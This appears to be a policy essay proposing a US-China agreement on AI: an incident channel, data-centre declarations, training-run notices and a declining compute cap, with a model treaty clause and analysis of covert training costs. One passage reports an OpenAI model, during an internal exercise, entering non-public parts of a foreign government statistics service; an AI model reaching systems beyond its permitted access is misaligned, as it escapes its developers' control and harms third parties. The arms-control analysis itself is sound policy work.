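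| Inspections | The treaty in force, with visits by invitation before that | Nothing between the two governments | Access to company secrets |

The incident hotline that the United States and China promised in September 2026 lacks a definition of an incident. The governments also have not announced who would staff it or what should happen after a message, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

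If the United States and China agreed to report AI incidents to each other, they would have to define "incident" carefully. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service, though OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. A definition limited to harm to the other party would exclude this event, because it affected neither China nor the United States. It would be better to require a message within 24 hours whenever an AI system gains unauthorized access to computers outside its developer's control, in any country. The president could accept that duty in an executive agreement, since it limits no weapons and commits the government only to pass on what it knows.

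Each government would declare its data centres above a certain size, listing each site's location, power supply and number of AI chips. New START's early exchange of site diagrams is a close precedent. Satellites can show a new building, its cooling equipment and its connection to the grid, so a government that left out a very large site would risk detection.

The power threshold would have to be low. If an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them can reach 10²⁶ operations in 116 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they need about 14 megawatts, which is modest for a modern data centre. A threshold of 10 megawatts would cover such a site, along with many that do no AI training. The biggest gap would be chips that companies rent in third countries, so each government would have to declare both the sites on its territory and the foreign capacity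 its companies use.

Governments could require notice before any training run expected to exceed 10²⁵ operations, much as the United States and Russia announce missile launches. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers who sell general-purpose models there to notify the European Commission when training passes that threshold. No such arrangement exists between the United States and China, and companies usually keep secret how much computation they use in training. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures would help its competitors.

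Parties would first dispute what counts as a run. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably both continue pretraining older models instead of starting from scratch. A company could take a model that has already used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, add 3 × 10²⁵ more and report only the second figure. The duty should therefore cover every operation that went into the finished model, no matter who carried it out or when.

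A cap on training compute is the provision most likely to need a vote in Congress, and it should be able to stay in force if the wider treaty fails. A separate interim agreement suits both needs. Until Congress votes, the two presidents could make parallel statements that neither country will do what the cap would forbid. The SALT I delegations agreed to similar restraint in May 1972.

Neither government could check compliance closely. A declared site with 20,000 H100s can do about 5 × 10²⁵ useful operations a month, so a training run there could reach the cap in two months. The site could instead spend those months answering customers' questions, which would look much the same from outside. Even if both governments complied fully, the cap would lose its effect as algorithms improved.

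A president's promise to China does not by itself oblige an American company to do anything. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from industry, which could support declarations and notices, but a general ban on training above a threshold would probably need a new statute.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms inside them. As the mechanisms improved, the chips could be put to more uses with fewer inspections. A duty to install equipment that does not yet exist cannot apply from signature. Governments could instead test competing designs at one or two sites in each country, just as the Open Skies signatories ran trial flights.

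A joint technical commission could run these tests from the first day. The International Law Commission points out that states can provisionally apply the part of a treaty that sets up a monitoring body, so that the body can start work before the treaty enters into force.

Routine inspections would probably have to wait until the treaty enters into force, because they expose the most information. The closest current equivalent is voluntary. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how it divides its computing power and promised to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

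METR's experience suggests how hard this would be between rivals. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If a company has to keep such details out of a friendly evaluator's report, it is unlikely to show them to inspectors from the country where its main competitors work.

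### Would a compute cap limit "armaments"?

The 1961 law on arms limits, 22 U.S.C. 2573(b), requires a treaty or an act of Congress only for significant limits on "armed forces or armaments", and nobody has applied it to AI training. Hotlines, declarations and notices do not limit anything, so the only doubt is whether the law covers a cap on training.

A president who wanted to avoid Congress would argue that a general-purpose AI model is not an armament, since the same model may draft contracts, answer students' questions and help a naval planner. The statute covers the armaments "of the United States", but private companies own most of the largest clusters of AI chips and train models mainly to sell them. Even if some models count as armaments, a cap well above anything the armed forces train for themselves might not be militarily significant.

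Congress could reply that the 1961 act defined arms control to include "armaments of all kinds". A limit on an ingredient can also limit a weapon. An agreement to stop making plutonium would restrict future bombs, even though some plutonium fuels reactors. The armed forces use commercial models, so a cap on companies would affect them even if they trained no models themselves. The executive branch would also have trouble denying the military importance of AI after President Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins."

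Whether the 1961 statute applies probably depends on whom the cap covers. A cap on the Defense Department's own training runs would stop the armed forces from building systems they might want, which is close to what Congress meant to control. A purely civilian cap would be more likely to fall outside the statute, but it would leave each government free to train large models in military data centres, and the other side would have little way of knowing. The cap a president could most safely adopt alone would therefore restrain the other country least.

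Asking Congress for a joint resolution would remove the doubt, but in 1972 the two governments needed 130 days from signing the Interim Agreement to bring it into force. At the current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would slightly more than double in that time, so the presidents have a strong reason to make their parallel statements on the day they sign.

### A model clause

The following clause would put these choices into a treaty, with the cap in an attached protocol that Congress could approve separately.

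1. From the date of signature, the Parties shall provisionally apply the articles on definitions, the incident channel and the Joint Commission.
2. They shall provisionally apply the article on declarations of data centres from the 45th day after signature, and the article on notice of training runs from the 90th day.
3. They shall apply the limit in the Interim Protocol on Training once each has notified the other that it has completed its national procedures for the Protocol.
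4. This article and the Protocol shall last for 12 months from signature. The Parties may extend both in writing, by six months at a time, to a maximum of 36 months.
5. The first limit shall be 10²⁶ operations, counting every stage of training. Every six months after it begins to apply, the limit shall fall to 40 percent of its previous level, though never below 10²⁵. The Joint Commission may instead choose any figure between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.
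6. A Party may leave by written notice, which shall take effect 90 days after the other Party receives it. Until then, it shall keep to all these provisions and shall begin no training run above the limit.
7. If one Party exceeds the limit, the other may suspend the Protocol at once by giving its reasons through the incident channel.

The 40 percent step roughly cancels the expected gain from better algorithms, since a sixfold gain per year is about 2.4-fold every six months. After 12 months the limit would be 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a model that would have taken about 9.6 × 10²⁵ at the start. The floor then stops the limit from falling much further. By the end of the maximum term, the limit would allow models that would originally have taken about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, some twenty times the original limit. By then the full treaty, with its own rules on chips, should have taken over.

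Legislators would approve the range from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in advance, so the Joint Commission could respond to new evidence without returning to them. The limit would fall even if the commission deadlocked, because a commission that had to agree on every cut would probably agree on very few. The commission could also pause the cuts if companies and governments both reached agreed milestones in monitoring AI systems, which would adopt the better part of Pachocki's idea.

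Unlike the SALT I rule, which allowed silos already under construction to be finished, this rule does not exempt training runs already under way. With an exemption, companies would rush to begin large runs before the deadline. The case for one is also weak because training is quick. A hundred thousand H100s can reach 10²⁶ operations in 12 days, and a company halfway through a run could stop and use the model it had.

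States can agree to stricter exit terms than ninety days' notice. When some European states agreed in 2009 to apply parts of Protocol 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights early, the arrangement would end only when the protocol entered into force or they jointly decided to end it. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept such terms for AI, because each would worry about a third country or a secret programme. Ninety days is enough time for the other side to respond and for officials to try to repair the arrangement.

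Short terms also have drawbacks. Companies would plan their largest training runs for the week after expiry, and officials would spend much of each year negotiating the next extension. If Congress had to vote every time, the arrangement would probably lapse by accident. The joint resolution should therefore authorize in advance all extensions up to 36 months, as the Senate did in 2010 when it approved New START with its option for a five-year extension.

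### Exit, secrecy and relative advantage

The notice clause would not stop a government from ignoring it, and the injured side could expect little more than an admission of responsibility. A cap on training offers better protection because it leaves both countries' chips in place. A government that discovered a breach could start its own large run within days, so the cheater would gain only the time it had stayed undetected. When the moratorium on nuclear tests ended in 1961, the Soviet Union had an advantage partly because the United States had let its test organization decline. AI companies would lose much less readiness because they would keep their data centres running for customers.

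Secret training is a more serious problem, and algorithmic progress makes it worse every year. The next table assumes that a covert project takes 116 days, that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year, and that 16 H100s still cost about $500,000, the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues.

| Years after signature | Operations for a model that first took 10²⁶ | H100s needed | Power | Cost of the chips |
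|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 14 megawatts | $310 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,700 | 2.3 megawatts | $52 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 280 | 0.4 megawatts | $9 million |

Satellites and electricity records might reveal the first project, but the last would fit in an ordinary office building. Another reply to backslashN's post also concludes from Anthropic's disclosure that covert projects are easier than planners had assumed, so a pause cannot last as long. On these assumptions, the register that Scher and colleagues propose, covering every group of more than 16 H100s, would remain useful for about three and a half years. This short useful life is a reason to begin work on chip monitoring at signature, even though the monitoring itself must wait.

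The table probably overstates how fast the danger grows, because gains that depend on scale help small projects less. A covert developer would also need computing power to run experiments and the finished model, and it could not sell the model widely without attracting attention. None of this offers much protection if a government wants only a few copies for cyberattacks.

American critics would object that China could use the pause to catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026 but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, ABC News reported. Scher and colleagues put the American lead at around six months. At the current rate of progress, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by a factor of about 3.2 in that time, which is roughly the advantage the United States would give up if its lead disappeared.

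A cap on the operations used in training would erase a lead in computing, because the country behind could train larger models until it reached the same ceiling. A lead in efficiency could survive or even grow, since the cap does not transfer anyone's algorithms. Lorica reports that Anthropic warned that companies could spend a pause on pretraining finding better ways to train. American and Chinese researchers would both do that, and the country with more chips for experiments would have an advantage.

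Chinese officials could make the opposite complaint, that a freeze preserves the leader's position. Either complaint can be right, depending on the level of the cap. If the cap is above anything either country has trained, the leader reaches it first and the other country has room to grow. If the cap is below both countries' largest models, neither can train another model that large, and the leader keeps its better ones. If the cap is between the two, the country behind can still train larger models, but it cannot use as much computing as the leader used for its largest.

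The limit in the model clause falls over time, so the cap on new training would soon be below many existing models and would increasingly favour the leader. China would probably ask for something in return. The United States could offer access to some American models or loosen its chip export policy, though more chips would give China the means to leave the agreement and train larger models. The United States could also stop using its own models above the cap, which would be fairer but would take products away from paying customers. In 1972 the Soviet Union got higher ceilings to balance American technology, and US senators then demanded equal numbers in the next treaty. An equal cap on new training that left unequal models in use would be easier to defend in Washington than in Beijing, and Beijing may accept it for 12 months at most.
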